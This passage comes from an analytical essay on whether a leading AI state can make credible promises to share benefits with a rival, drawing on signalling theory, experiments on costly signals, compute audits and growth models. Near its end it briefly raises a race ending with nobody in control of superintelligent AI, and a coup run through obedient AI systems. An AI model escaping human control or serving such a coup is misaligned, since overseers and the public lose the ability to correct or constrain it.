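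Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar effect of uncertainty in a model where two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Pausing is rational in more circumstances when states are less sure what it would take to build superintelligence, and when winning brings a smaller advantage over the loser. Racing is most tempting when the two states are almost level. The model's measure of the winner's advantage accounts for benefits that spill over to the loser, so a sharing promise that the rival believed should reduce the pressure to race.

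Such doubts may not last. If AI progress convinced the rival that this leader would become dominant, the overall risk in the example would rise from 9 to 30 per cent, and the signal that was enough before would no longer be enough. It makes sense for the rival to wait now only if it could still act once it was convinced. Its doubts also make the promise less attractive, because a government that doubts AI will transform the leader's economy will not expect much from a share of the proceeds.

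### Hedging as a screen

A rival can also protect itself while it waits. The limited containment that Yoder suggests would do this and help screen out deceptive leaders.

Suppose the rival spends 2 on keeping a smaller AI programme running, which halves both the rival's loss from a broken promise and the deceptive leader's gain. The rival now loses 50 if the leader reneges, so it can wait at a risk of up to 16 per cent instead of 10. That is still below the 20 per cent risk it starts with in the running example. But the deceptive leader now gains only 20, so a penalty or deposit of 20 is enough to deter it, instead of 40.

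Hedging can also make a payment informative. Suppose an honest leader values partnership with the rival at 30. It will pay up to 40 to be believed, because being believed also averts preventive action. A deceptive leader that gains 40 from betrayal will pay up to 50, so it can match any payment the honest leader would make. If the hedge cuts the gain from betrayal to 20 and, by souring relations, cuts the value of the partnership to 25, the honest leader will pay up to 35 and the deceptive one only up to 30. Only an honest leader would then pay more than 30. If the hedge reduced the value of the partnership as much as the gain from betrayal, the payment would not distinguish the two.

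Under Stafford and Trager's pact, a rival that continued its own research would be cheating. They think a little cheating could help, because being able to continue some research might persuade a reluctant rival to join. A treaty could openly allow a small research programme, so that the leader would not have to guess whether the rival was hedging or preparing to race.

### Whether there will be a period without retaliation

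The two camps disagree more about whether the rival will ever be unable to retaliate than about trust. Katzke and Futerman observe that if deterrence still works after one state has built superintelligence, that state does not have a decisive military advantage. Its promise to share benefits would then be an ordinary promise between states that can still hurt each other.

In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive one state's lead in AI. To escape it, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed practically all of the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Both would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test beforehand, and the rival would be working on countermeasures. Fearon points to North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Its nuclear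 weapons still make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority has not persuaded it to give them up. He does not discuss promises there, but if he is right, a leader's rise would weaken its rival much less than it does in his 1995 model of preventive war.

Others doubt that any state will get far enough ahead. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, expect the major powers to reach each milestone too close together for any one of them to reshape the world order. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects many small steps, with progress much faster in some fields than in others. He thinks promises alone are too weak because the United States and China trust each other so little. He would use them as a baseline for further measures while each state kept its ability to retaliate.

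Hendrycks and Khoja think that a leader could pull away much faster if AI systems took over AI research, and that states cannot stake their security on this not happening. They cite projections that the process would take months to years. That would give rivals time to respond before the leader became dominant, but might leave them helpless afterwards. A rival that fears this outcome could act on that fear even if Fearon is right because, as Mueller stresses, decisions for war depend on what leaders believe.

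Even if nuclear deterrence survived and protected the rival from conquest, it might not enforce a promise to share benefits. Fearon expects nuclear threats to work on matters that are vital to the state making them, and a late payment or an outdated model is not vital. To enforce its share, the rival would need a smaller threat, such as the threat to resume racing in Stafford and Trager's pact. It could lose that threat by falling too far behind, long before the leader could defeat it in a war, and might then have no way to collect what the leader had promised.

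## What a rival can observe

A rival that may lose its power to retaliate has to judge the leader's promise while it can still retaliate, using only what it can observe. In the models, a signal works because the rival knows what it costs the leader, but a real government has to estimate that cost from press reports, spies and whatever the leader publishes.

| Signal | What the rival must see | What it must then judge |
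|---|---|---|
| Sinking costs | The payment | How large it is beside the leader's total resources, and whether the leader would have made it anyway |
| Tying hands | The commitment and the penalty for breaking it | Whether the people who could punish a breach would find out and act |
| Installment costs | The contract for future payments | Whether the leader can get out of it |
| Reducible costs | The deposit and the terms of its return | How badly the leader wants it back, and whether the holder would really keep it |

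The rival can observe a payment that the leader has already made, but it must predict a future penalty, which depends on voters, legislators or courts that the leader usually knows better. A commitment can therefore fail even when the leader would keep it. Suppose the penalty for a breach is 60, and the leader sees a nine in ten chance that voters would impose it. Its expected loss is 54, more than the 40 that a deceptive leader gains by reneging, so even a deceptive leader would keep its word. But if the rival puts the chance at only one in two, it calculates an expected loss of 30, concludes that a deceptive leader would renege, and takes preventive action, and both sides lose 10. The opposite mistake is worse for the rival, which may lose 100 if it waits because it counts on a punishment that the leader does not expect.

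### A payment is easier to see than to interpret

A transfer of money is the most visible way for the leader to sink a cost, because the recipient can count the money as it arrives. If the leader instead destroyed gold of the same value, the rival would have to check that the gold was real and had belonged to the leader.

A payment can separate honest leaders from deceptive ones only through its net cost, which is the amount paid minus what the leader would have spent anyway and what it expects to get back. Patell and Guest apply this reasoning to research on making AI systems follow written rules of behaviour. Developers and governments want this research for their own reasons, so their spending on it is weak evidence of restraint unless they also make a public promise.

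In the earlier example of a valuable partnership, only an honest leader would pay between 50 and 70 to be believed. But if the leader spends 60 on data centres for other countries and privately expects to earn 15 from their customers, its net cost is 45, which a deceptive leader would also accept.

If the rival knows only that the leader's return is between 0 and 15, it must allow for a deceptive leader that would spend up to 65. An honest leader with no return would still spend no more than 70. The range of payments that would distinguish an honest leader from a deceptive one is then only 5 wide instead of 20, and it disappears if the return could be as high as 20.

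### Judging the size of a sacrifice

The rival also has to know how much the leader has. Outsiders have recently been wrong about this in AI, even about a closely watched company. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American developer Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the computing power used to train the company's models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some among the most capable anywhere.

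An outsider who made this mistake would underestimate some of a leader's gestures and overestimate others. Suppose a rival believed that training a leading model took 10²⁷ operations. If the leader gave another country enough computing time for 10²⁶ operations, the rival would think the gift covered a tenth of a model, although it would be enough to train most of that year's Claude models. If the leader instead promised not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the rival would think it was making a drastic sacrifice, although the leader might have to change very little.

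Computing power is also only one input to a model. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. A rival can count the chips the leader ships abroad, but it cannot easily see whether the leader has withheld the methods that would make them useful.

Other developers have the same difficulty. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes comments by the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He believes his company trains models more efficiently than its competitors, but says it cannot see their figures. He also concedes that publishing its own figures has competitive downsides. A leader that wanted a rival to know how much it was giving would have to accept similar downsides in addition to the gift itself.

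Total spending is easier to estimate. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in the whole of 2023. The rival can compare a payment with the total, but the comparison soon goes out of date. If spending quadruples each year, a payment equal to a tenth of this year's spending would be a fortieth of next year's.

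Rivals may also count private resources as the state's. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American power. The US government might therefore think it had given up a great deal from its own budget, while the Chinese government compared the gift with everything American companies owned.

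One remedy is for AI companies to log every use of their computing power and publish the totals by purpose, as Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They designed the scheme to verify a slowdown in AI research. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share of a company's computing power used for work on more capable models from 66 per cent to 20 per cent. They think basic disclosure would be too easy to cheat, but that further auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to deceive.

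Similar audits might work better for sharing. Recipients can count the computing time they get, so the only unknown is the leader's total. If auditors could measure that total to within 6 per cent, a leader that reported giving away a tenth of its computing power would be giving between about 9.4 and 10.6 per cent. But the leader would have to let the auditors into its military data centres, or the total would leave out the computing power that worried the rival most. A promise to share a fixed amount needs no audit, but economic growth can make that amount trivial.

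Auditors also have to keep some evidence secret. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company. It gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and say which of its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. Even with full access to that evidence, METR found that much of it had several plausible readings.

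A rival government would be in a weaker position than METR. It would have to trust an auditor from the leader's side or demand access for its own auditors, who might bring home the methods the leader wanted to protect. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Evaluators from countries that both sides trusted could make such a plan more useful to a rival.

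### What a gift is for

A rival that knew exactly what a gift cost might still not know what the leader hoped to achieve with it. Yoder calls this problem issue ambiguity. Two states can have compatible aims on some issues and conflicting aims on others, and each worries mainly about the few issues that matter most to it. The receiver of a signal therefore doesn't know what the sender wants on each issue or how much the sender cares about that issue compared with the others. Yoder likens this to an equation with two unknowns, which has no single solution.

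China's claims in the South China Sea are his main example. China might want the area for its natural resources or for reasons of national identity, which would do little harm to American interests. It might also want regional military power or control over shipping, which would do a great deal of harm. The same Chinese conduct fits all four motives. A state with hostile aims has good reason to encourage the harmless interpretation, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s when it presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans.

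States that make threats have less reason to hide their priorities, because they want concessions on the issues they care about most. In the 1960s the United States admitted that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to defend Berlin more believable. A leading state that offers reassurance cannot gain credibility as easily, because a deceptive one would also describe its motives in whatever way its rival found least alarming.

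A rival can interpret the leader's sharing of AI in at least three ways. The leader may be generous, it may want foreign customers before its competitors reach them, or it may want influence over states that come to depend on its systems. The chips and models would be the same in each case. If every honest leader would share, and nine in ten deceptive leaders would share for commercial reasons alone, then seeing the leader share only lowers the rival's estimate of the chance of a broken promise in the running example from 20 per cent to about 18. That is still well above the 10 per cent at which the rival could wait.

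A leader that gives away medical AI may really want people in other countries to be healthier and still intend to dominate its rival militarily. The gift is then good evidence of the leader's aims in medicine, but the rival's decision on preventive action depends on the leader's aims in security. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that general-purpose models make it easier to turn civilian AI to military use, and so harder to tell why a state is developing or deploying them. The leader's army could use the same model that serves foreign hospitals.

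This ambiguity can also hurt an honest leading state. In the late nineteenth century, the United States quarrelled with Britain over issues in the Western Hemisphere that mattered far more to the United States than to Britain. Once the United States got its way there, the two countries largely agreed on the wider issues that remained, so the early quarrels had been a poor guide to American aims. Similarly, a leading state that withheld its newest AI model for fear that terrorists would use it might look hostile to a rival that saw only the refusal.

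A rival may also be unsure who is sending the signal. CSET points out that private companies lead much of AI innovation and may have different interests from their home governments. If an American company cut its prices for foreign users, a rival could read this as government policy or as an ordinary attempt to win customers.

The leader can narrow the possible motives for its giving by choosing gifts that serve fewer of its own purposes. Unconditional cash wins no customers for its AI companies, although recipients can still come to depend on regular payments. The leader could also let recipients choose between cash and access to its models. A leader that mainly wanted customers or influence would be reluctant to make that offer, because many recipients might take the cash.

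### Public laws and secret programmes

If the leader's legislature passes a law requiring the government to pay a tenth of its AI tax revenue to other states, a rival can read the law and learn what the government has promised, when the payments are due and which court or committee could object. The rival knows much less about what would happen if the government secretly broke the promise.

Patell and Guest describe a way to keep such secrets in the United States. The Defense Department protects its most sensitive technologies through Special Access Programs. For some of these, the Secretary of Defense can waive the usual reports to Congress and inform only the chair, the senior minority member and two staff members of each defence and intelligence committee. Most legislators could not punish a misuse of AI hidden this way because they would not know about it, and a rival abroad could not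 tell how many legislators did know.

Patell and Guest suggest that the department could end these waivers for weapons derived from AI, but they warn that the change might make the rival think such weapons were coming. A reform that gave legislators more power to punish a breach could therefore also give the rival a new reason for preventive action.

To be sure that the leader was not hiding a dangerous system, the rival might have to track large amounts of computing power inside the leader's territory. Kaplan's figures suggest that this would be harder than many people had assumed. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the online forum LessWrong, argues that if leading models need so little computing power, data centres too small to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous ones. A reply noted that the figures cover most of the models released that year, so the strongest may have needed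 more computing power.

Recipients would notice if money or access stopped, but they cannot check a promise to share the leader's best model without knowing what the leader has kept for itself. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that a chart Anthropic published with Kaplan's article showed three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. A foreign government with access to Fable 5.2 could not have told from using it that a better model existed. A promise to share a named model, or one that passes an agreed test, would be easier to check.

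The public cannot punish a leader for breaking a secret promise, such as the wartime atomic agreements between Britain and the United States. Even when the promise is public and the breach is visible, the rival has to predict whether anyone in the leader's country would care. If a payment arrived a month late and legislators demanded an explanation, the rival would have some evidence that they would resist a larger breach. It could not learn this from a leader that always paid on time.

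### How people respond to costly signals

Experiments show how people respond when they do see a cost. The main ones tested threats, and none tested a promise to share benefits.

In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) had people play signalling games for real rewards, online and in a laboratory at MIT. He randomly gave some senders a stronger motive to stand firm, and let senders pay a small cost to back up a threat. He set the cost so that, in equilibrium, only the resolute would pay it. Senders with more resolve were more likely to pay, roughly as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, receivers were as likely to give way when the sender had paid nothing as when it had sunk a cost. When the threat was free, 51 per cent of receivers gave way online and 56 per cent in the laboratory.

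If a rival reacted like these receivers, an honest leader would gain nothing by sinking 10 to avoid preventive action. If the rival would have attacked without the payment, it would still attack, and the leader would lose 20 instead of 10.

Quek later tested whether a larger cost mattered, and compared all four of his mechanisms. In December 2017, he ran survey experiments with 1,707 American adults. Each read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that the threat's cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. Respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat if Z stayed, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These were the average scores.

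| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high-cost threat was more credible than a free one for every kind of cost except installment costs, where the difference was not statistically significant. Low costs helped only if the sender could recover them. For the other three kinds, the low-cost threat scored slightly below the free one, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Quek sees this as support for Fearon's idea that a half-hearted signal suggests weak resolve. It may also help explain the results of the earlier games, in which the cost was 2 on the same scale.

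The table is a poor guide to which kind of cost works best. All four threats in the first column carried no cost, yet their average scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording of the descriptions alone therefore changed the average by 1.34 points, almost three times the effect of tying hands at a high cost. Reducible costs produced the largest rise, 1.84 points, but they started from the lowest score and ended with almost the same score as tying hands.

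Quek also told his respondents exactly what the signal cost and how high the scale went, but a real rival would lack that information. A payment of fifty billion dollars might be a 10 on the scale for one leader and a 2 for another with large hidden resources. If the rival cannot tell which, it may mistake a real sacrifice for a half-hearted one.

His respondents were also ordinary citizens, whereas officials would make the decision in a real crisis. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, the Israeli parliament. Both tying hands and sinking costs affected how resolute the legislators and the Israeli public thought a state was. The legislators differed considerably in how credible they found the signals, and these differences tracked their general outlook on foreign policy more closely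 than their military or political experience. A leading state therefore cannot count on a fixed response to a costly promise, since a change of government in the rival state could change how officials there interpret the same payment.

Unlike Quek's games, which measured behaviour, these surveys measured beliefs. A government might find a signal more credible and still not change its decision, especially if the decision depends on a threshold. In the running example, a signal that lowered the perceived risk of a broken promise from 20 to 12 per cent would count as a large success in a survey, but the rival would still take preventive action.

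The evidence on conciliatory gestures is less encouraging than the evidence on threats. Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, surveyed a representative sample of Americans about a foreign state that moved its troops. Respondents saw mobilizing even a small part of an army as a credible sign of aggression, but they did not see withdrawing even a large part as conciliatory. Recipients might respond better to money or AI services, which benefit them directly, than to a troop withdrawal. But if the same bias applied, a leader would need a much larger signal to reassure a rival than to frighten it.

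Patell and Guest favour combining several measures that would each be too weak alone. Quek's results cast some doubt on this strategy, because most of his small signals did no better than free ones, but he did not test several together. CSET notes that multiple signals can reinforce or contradict each other. If a leading state sent ten modest gifts while expanding a secret military programme, its rival might pay more attention to rumours of the programme than to the gifts.

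## What still binds a leader that no longer needs partners

Even if a rival could measure every cost exactly, it would be doing so before the leader became dominant. The promise has to hold afterwards, when the leader may gain more by breaking it and have less to fear from those it lets down. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. They distinguish it from the type-shift problem, in which the leader's aims may also change as its power grows.

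### A penalty that stands still

In the running example, a deceptive leader gains 40 by reneging, so a penalty of 50 would leave it 10 worse off, and it keeps its promise. If advances in AI raise the gain to 400, the leader comes out 350 ahead by reneging, even after the same penalty. A rival that expects this change has no reason to find the penalty reassuring even today.

The penalty may shrink too. Suppose the penalty of 50 comes from other states refusing deals worth 5 a year to the leader. If each year's gains count for nine tenths of the previous year's, those deals are worth 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 in total. If the leader's growth then cuts their value to 0.5 a year, the penalty falls to 5. The gain from reneging, which was four fifths of the penalty at the start, is now 80 times the penalty.

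Yoder explains why a state's conduct may change as it grows even if its aims do not. A rising state with limited resources cannot pursue all its goals at once, so it may neglect those that would bring it into conflict with the other side. Once it is stronger, it can pursue them too. A leader that shares willingly today may do so only because it has more urgent uses for its power than a dispute over sharing.

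### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Foreign penalties weaken as the leader needs less from abroad. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative article from the research organisation Forethought, describes how a country could become dominant without attacking anyone. Advanced AI and robots would let it turn output into more labour, which would produce more output, so larger economies might grow faster than smaller ones. If an economy of size 60 grew by 6 per cent a year and one of size 40 by 4 per cent, the gap between them would keep widening.

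However, countries that trade with each other grow more as a single economy would, so the rest of the world could together outgrow a leader that produced less than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise could take the United States to about 70 per cent.

Even then, the leader would need some foreign goods. No country can make advanced chips alone without a large initial loss of output. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a sudden end to trade temporarily cuts every country's output to a third. A leader that started with more than half of world output would keep that share, and could use it to demand better terms of trade. It could also avoid the sudden loss by gradually reducing its dependence on foreign goods.

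Forethought sees copying as a larger obstacle. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, and American AI companies would compete to sell them their services. Much of the new machinery would therefore be built abroad, where others could learn from it. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that leaks would become rarer anyway, because if AI systems did the research, no human would know the most sensitive secrets and no human spy could join the team.

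The form of sharing affects how long the leader needs partners. Sending robots and AI services abroad also spreads technology that helps others keep up, while sending only cash lets the leader keep that technology at home. A leader that began blocking foreign sales of its most useful machines would give its rival an early warning, even if it still made every promised payment on time.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study when an early lead lasts between two blocs that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Some leads fade as the follower copies and invests, while others grow because better AI speeds up further research or because the leader reinvests its extra income in hardware. A shorter article with the same title gives the results of 4,000 runs with different assumptions. In 40 to 60 per cent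 of them, depending on the version of the model, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing.

Those percentages describe the assumptions Sytsma tried and are not forecasts. The model also leaves out allies, third countries and military power, and assumes that AI can fully replace human labour. Its results on timing are still useful to a rival deciding how long to rely on a promise. When AI accelerated its own development, the leader typically took about ten years to reach the hundredfold gap, but sometimes only three. Weak countermeasures taken early worked better than strong ones taken late.

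In one test, the follower slowed the leader's research and restricted its ability to expand. This prevented lasting dominance in over 90 per cent of the cases driven by reinvestment and wider use, even when the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own. It worked in only 12 per cent of the cases in which AI accelerated its own development. A rival that waits for a clear breach may therefore respond too late to make much difference.

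### Penalties from abroad

Trade partners could punish a leader by refusing to supply it. Suppose the leader produces 100 a year on the scale of the running example, and a boycott cuts its output by two thirds. If it needs a year to recover, it loses about 67, more than the 40 it gains by reneging. If advanced AI lets it replace the missing supplies in five weeks, it loses only about 6.

A reputation for keeping promises is valuable to a leader that expects to need more agreements. Patell and Guest point out that states normally hold each other to account because they will deal with each other again. A dominant leader may care little about those later dealings. Patell and Guest expect that breaking the promise would still do some damage to the leader's reputation, but doubt that this would be enough to make the promise credible.

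If the leader no longer needs its allies, their threat to leave no longer constrains it. But Forethought also considers a case in which a group of allies together outgrows the rest of the world. The leader would then still need its allies, and they could make their cooperation depend on its continuing to share. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, while the United States alone does not.

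The allies might also worry that the leader would exclude them next. Forethought gives the example of a hundred people who each control an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Allies that foresee this have a reason to object when the leader breaks its word to anyone. Forethought doubts that this fear would always restrain them, because a shared ideology could hold the bloc together. The allies would therefore be least likely to protect a rival they all distrust.

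### Penalties at home

Voters and courts can punish a government even if it needs nothing from abroad. But Snyder and Borghard gave two reasons for voters to punish a broken commitment, and both weaken once their country is dominant. A country that no longer needs agreements loses little when others stop believing it, and voters are unlikely to see a breach that made their country richer as a sign of incompetence.

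Voters may object on moral grounds instead. Forethought thinks many Americans would dislike shutting other democracies out of trade, especially if doing so also made the United States poorer. It thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to try to outgrow authoritarian countries. American values might therefore protect a promise to share with France better than a promise to share with China.

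A law has an advantage over public opinion because a court can order the government to pay whether or not voters like the recipient. But the order works only if officials carry it out. Today, a government would need many people's cooperation to defy a court, and some might refuse. Forethought describes how a small group could stage a coup and use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. Such a group would need far fewer human officials and could ignore voters, courts and legislators together, so these domestic penalties are less independent of each other than they look.

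Less extreme changes could also weaken domestic opposition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI may shift income from workers to the owners of capital. A government that raised most of its revenue from a few AI companies would depend less on workers' taxes and have less to fear from a strike. Those companies might gain influence over the government instead.

The companies' influence could support sharing, because they would lose business if the government cut off foreign users. That loss would grow with the market, unlike a penalty fixed in advance. Forethought expects competition between several AI companies to spread technology for this reason. A single company working closely with the government would have less need to compete for foreign customers. Companies would also defend paid services more readily than free ones, so their lobbying might keep a service open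 without keeping it affordable.

Patell and Guest suggest building some of the resistance to breaking a promise into AI systems. A developer's model specification sets out how its AI should behave. The leader's government could use it to require its systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. There could also be a public procedure for changing the rule, and audits if anyone removed it. For a sharing promise, a similar rule could require the systems that manage public spending to make every payment due by law. Patell and Guest expect such rules to be only a minor obstacle to breaking a promise, and a government that controlled the specification could rewrite it.

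### Could AI enforce the promise?

More capable AI might make stronger commitments possible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists this among the ways AI could reduce conflict, along with helping to monitor arms agreements. The paper sets these possibilities against the danger that fears of a changing balance of power would make war more likely.

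Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* discusses a neutral system that would act as arbitrator, checking whether AI parties intend to keep their promises. The main difficulty is that the arbitrator has to be much more capable than the parties it checks and has to keep growing as they improve. The same difficulty would arise with states. If one state had the best AI and most of the computing power, no arbitrator could stay ahead of it without its help, and a leader that meant to deceive its rival could withhold that help.

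Leskelä also considers letting the parties inspect each other directly, and finds this least plausible when their abilities are far apart, because the more capable party might hide something that the other could not recognise. States that wanted to rely on either method would therefore have to set it up while their abilities were still close, and then prevent the leader from becoming too capable for it to work.

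### What an early payment shows about a later leader

A sunk payment never depended on anyone's power to punish the leader, so the leader does not undermine it by becoming too powerful to punish. But even if the payment proved that the present government was honest, the rival would still have to consider that the government might be replaced or change its mind.

The rival can accept at most a one-in-ten chance that an honest leader will turn deceptive before it can exploit its dominance, the same limit as when it doubts the leader's present honesty. If that chance is p, the rival loses 100p on average by waiting and 10 by acting preventively, so it waits only if p is at most 10/100. In general, Patell and Guest find, the limit is the rival's loss from preventive action divided by its loss from betrayal. They assume that the rival starts out certain of the leader's honesty and that a leader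 that turns deceptive will renege. A penalty of 50 deters such a leader while it would gain 40 by reneging, but not once the power shift raises that gain to 400, so the type shift becomes dangerous again.

How long the leader takes to become dominant also matters. If each election had a one-in-ten chance of producing a deceptive government, the rival could wait through one election but not two, because two would raise the chance of getting such a government to 19 per cent.

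A promise to share also has to hold in every year after the leader becomes dominant. Extending the example, suppose that the leader could break its promise in any year from next year onwards, that the rival would lose 100 whenever this happened, and that the rival gave a loss nine tenths as much weight for each year it was delayed. If the leader's dominance were permanent, the rival could wait only if the chance of betrayal were below about 1.2 per cent a year.

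Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, and continuing diplomacy so that the rival regularly gets new evidence of the leader's aims. If the leader kept sharing after it became dominant, that would be much better evidence, because nothing would be forcing it to. But the rival would get it after its best chance to act had passed.

A change of aims could come from AI as well as from people. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race to build AI far more capable than humans could end with nobody in control of it. A rival that feared this would have to include the risk in its estimate of p, because even an honest government could not keep its promise if it had lost control of the systems that ran its economy. A payment from that government could not reassure the rival about this risk.

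### When sharing becomes cheap

Growth makes betrayal more tempting, but it also makes a fixed promise easier to keep. A richer leader may not think the savings from breaking it are worth the trouble.

One way to put numbers on this is to assume logarithmic utility, as economists often do, which means that each doubling of the leader's resources is worth the same to it. If the leader has W and gives away x, it loses ln(W ÷ (W − x)) in utility, where ln is the natural logarithm. The following figures are an illustration, not an estimate of how any government would value money.

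| Promise | Cost when the leader has 100 | Cost when the leader has 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Give 10 units | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| Give 10 per cent | 0.105 | 0.105 |

After the leader's resources have grown tenfold, it loses about a tenth as much by keeping the fixed promise, but just as much as before by keeping the percentage promise. A weak motive might therefore be enough to sustain a fixed promise. Suppose the embarrassment of breaking its word would be a loss of 0.05 on this scale. With resources of 100, the leader would rather break either promise. With 1,000, it would keep a promise of 10 units but still break a promise of 10 per cent.

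Nobody knows how soon growth on this scale might come, if it comes at all. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) reports forecasts that AI will add between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year, it would become ten times larger in about eight years at the highest forecast rate and in about 111 years at the lowest.

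The leader might not need tenfold growth. In the growth model in RAND's *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, an economy that adopts AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, is nearly four times as large by 2045 as one that limits AI to tools. If the leader's resources grew fourfold, from 100 to 400, giving away 10 units would be a loss of 0.025, half the loss from the embarrassment of breaking its word.

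A promise to pay a fixed sum becomes easier to keep as the leader grows richer, because the sum is a smaller share of its wealth. Ten units are a tenth of the wealth of a leader that owns 100, but only a hundredth if it owns 1,000. Poorer recipients could therefore fall further behind even if the leader never missed a payment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that AI's effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than twice its effect in low-income countries. A sum that small relative to the leader's wealth would be of little use to a rival that wanted to keep up.

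The promised payment could instead grow more slowly than the leader's economy. If the leader gave 10 units when it had 100 and 30 units when it had 1,000, the recipient would get three times as much. The leader would lose 0.030 by making the later payment, less than the 0.05 it would lose through the embarrassment of breaking its promise. Recipients would share in the growth, and the promise would be easier to keep than one of a fixed percentage.

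The results also depend on what the leader wants money for. A government that wants comfort and security for its citizens may value each additional dollar less as it grows richer. If that value fell faster than logarithmic utility implies, giving away even a fixed percentage would become a smaller sacrifice. A government that wants to outcompete every other state may keep wanting more however rich it gets. Forethought notes that only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A leader that hoped to claim most of the rest might want every resource it could get, and might see generous sharing as help for its competitors.

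### Saving a bill or buying dominance

A leader may stop sharing just to save money or as part of an attempt to dominate the recipient. Growth affects these two temptations differently.

Suppose the leader owes one last payment of 10 and has put down a deposit of 10 that it will lose if it does not pay. Breaking the promise saves 10 and costs 10, whether the leader owns 100 or 1,000. Growth makes the payment and the deposit less important to the leader in the same proportion. If the leader instead owes 10 per cent of its resources, growth from 100 to 1,000 raises the payment from 10 to 100, and a deposit of 10 is then far too small.

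If dominating other states would increase the leader's resources by half, the leader would need a deposit of 50 to offset the gain when it has 100 units of resources, and 500 when it has 1,000. Patell and Guest suggest that the leader could deposit things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. These might keep their value better than money, but a government willing to dominate the world for its resources might also be willing to lose them.

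A leader can also promise things other than money. Giving foreign hospitals access to an AI service may become cheaper as computing costs fall, but giving a rival the leader's best model could become riskier, because the rival might use it to end the leader's dominance. The argument that sharing becomes cheap therefore applies best to benefits that don't change the balance of power, and a rival that fears domination has the most reason to want benefits that do.

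If dominance lets the leader cancel any contract without consequence, its remaining installment costs become only promises. The table compares installment costs with the other kinds of cost, assuming the leader no longer needs partners.

| Kind of cost | Before dominance | After dominance, if reneging only saves a bill | After dominance, if reneging secures control over others |
|---|---|---|---|
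| Tying hands, with punishment abroad | Deters a breach if allies or trade partners would act and the leader needs them | Little force, although even a small loss of reputation may protect a cheap promise | Almost no force |
| Tying hands, with punishment at home | Deters a breach if voters, legislators or courts would act | Can still work if elections and courts remain independent | Probably too weak, and absent if the leader has escaped domestic control |
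| Sinking costs | Can inform the rival only if honest leaders would pay more than deceptive ones | Recipients may keep what they received, but nothing secures further payments | Does not reduce the temptation |
| Installment costs | Inform the rival no better than sinking costs, and only if the leader cannot stop paying | Continue only if something else prevents cancellation | The leader can cancel them |
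| Reducible costs | Deter a breach if the deposit is at least as large as the gain | Can still work if the deposit covers the remaining bill and the leader will not seize it | Probably too small, and the leader may take the deposit by force |

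## Sharing promises in practice: atomic energy after 1943 and AI since 2025

When the Second World War ended, only the United States had atomic bombs. It had promised Britain, its partner in building them, that the two countries would keep working together after victory. Within a year it passed a law that ended most of this cooperation. The promise failed even though Britain was an ally, which made it easier to keep than a promise between the United States and China would be.

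### What Britain had to offer

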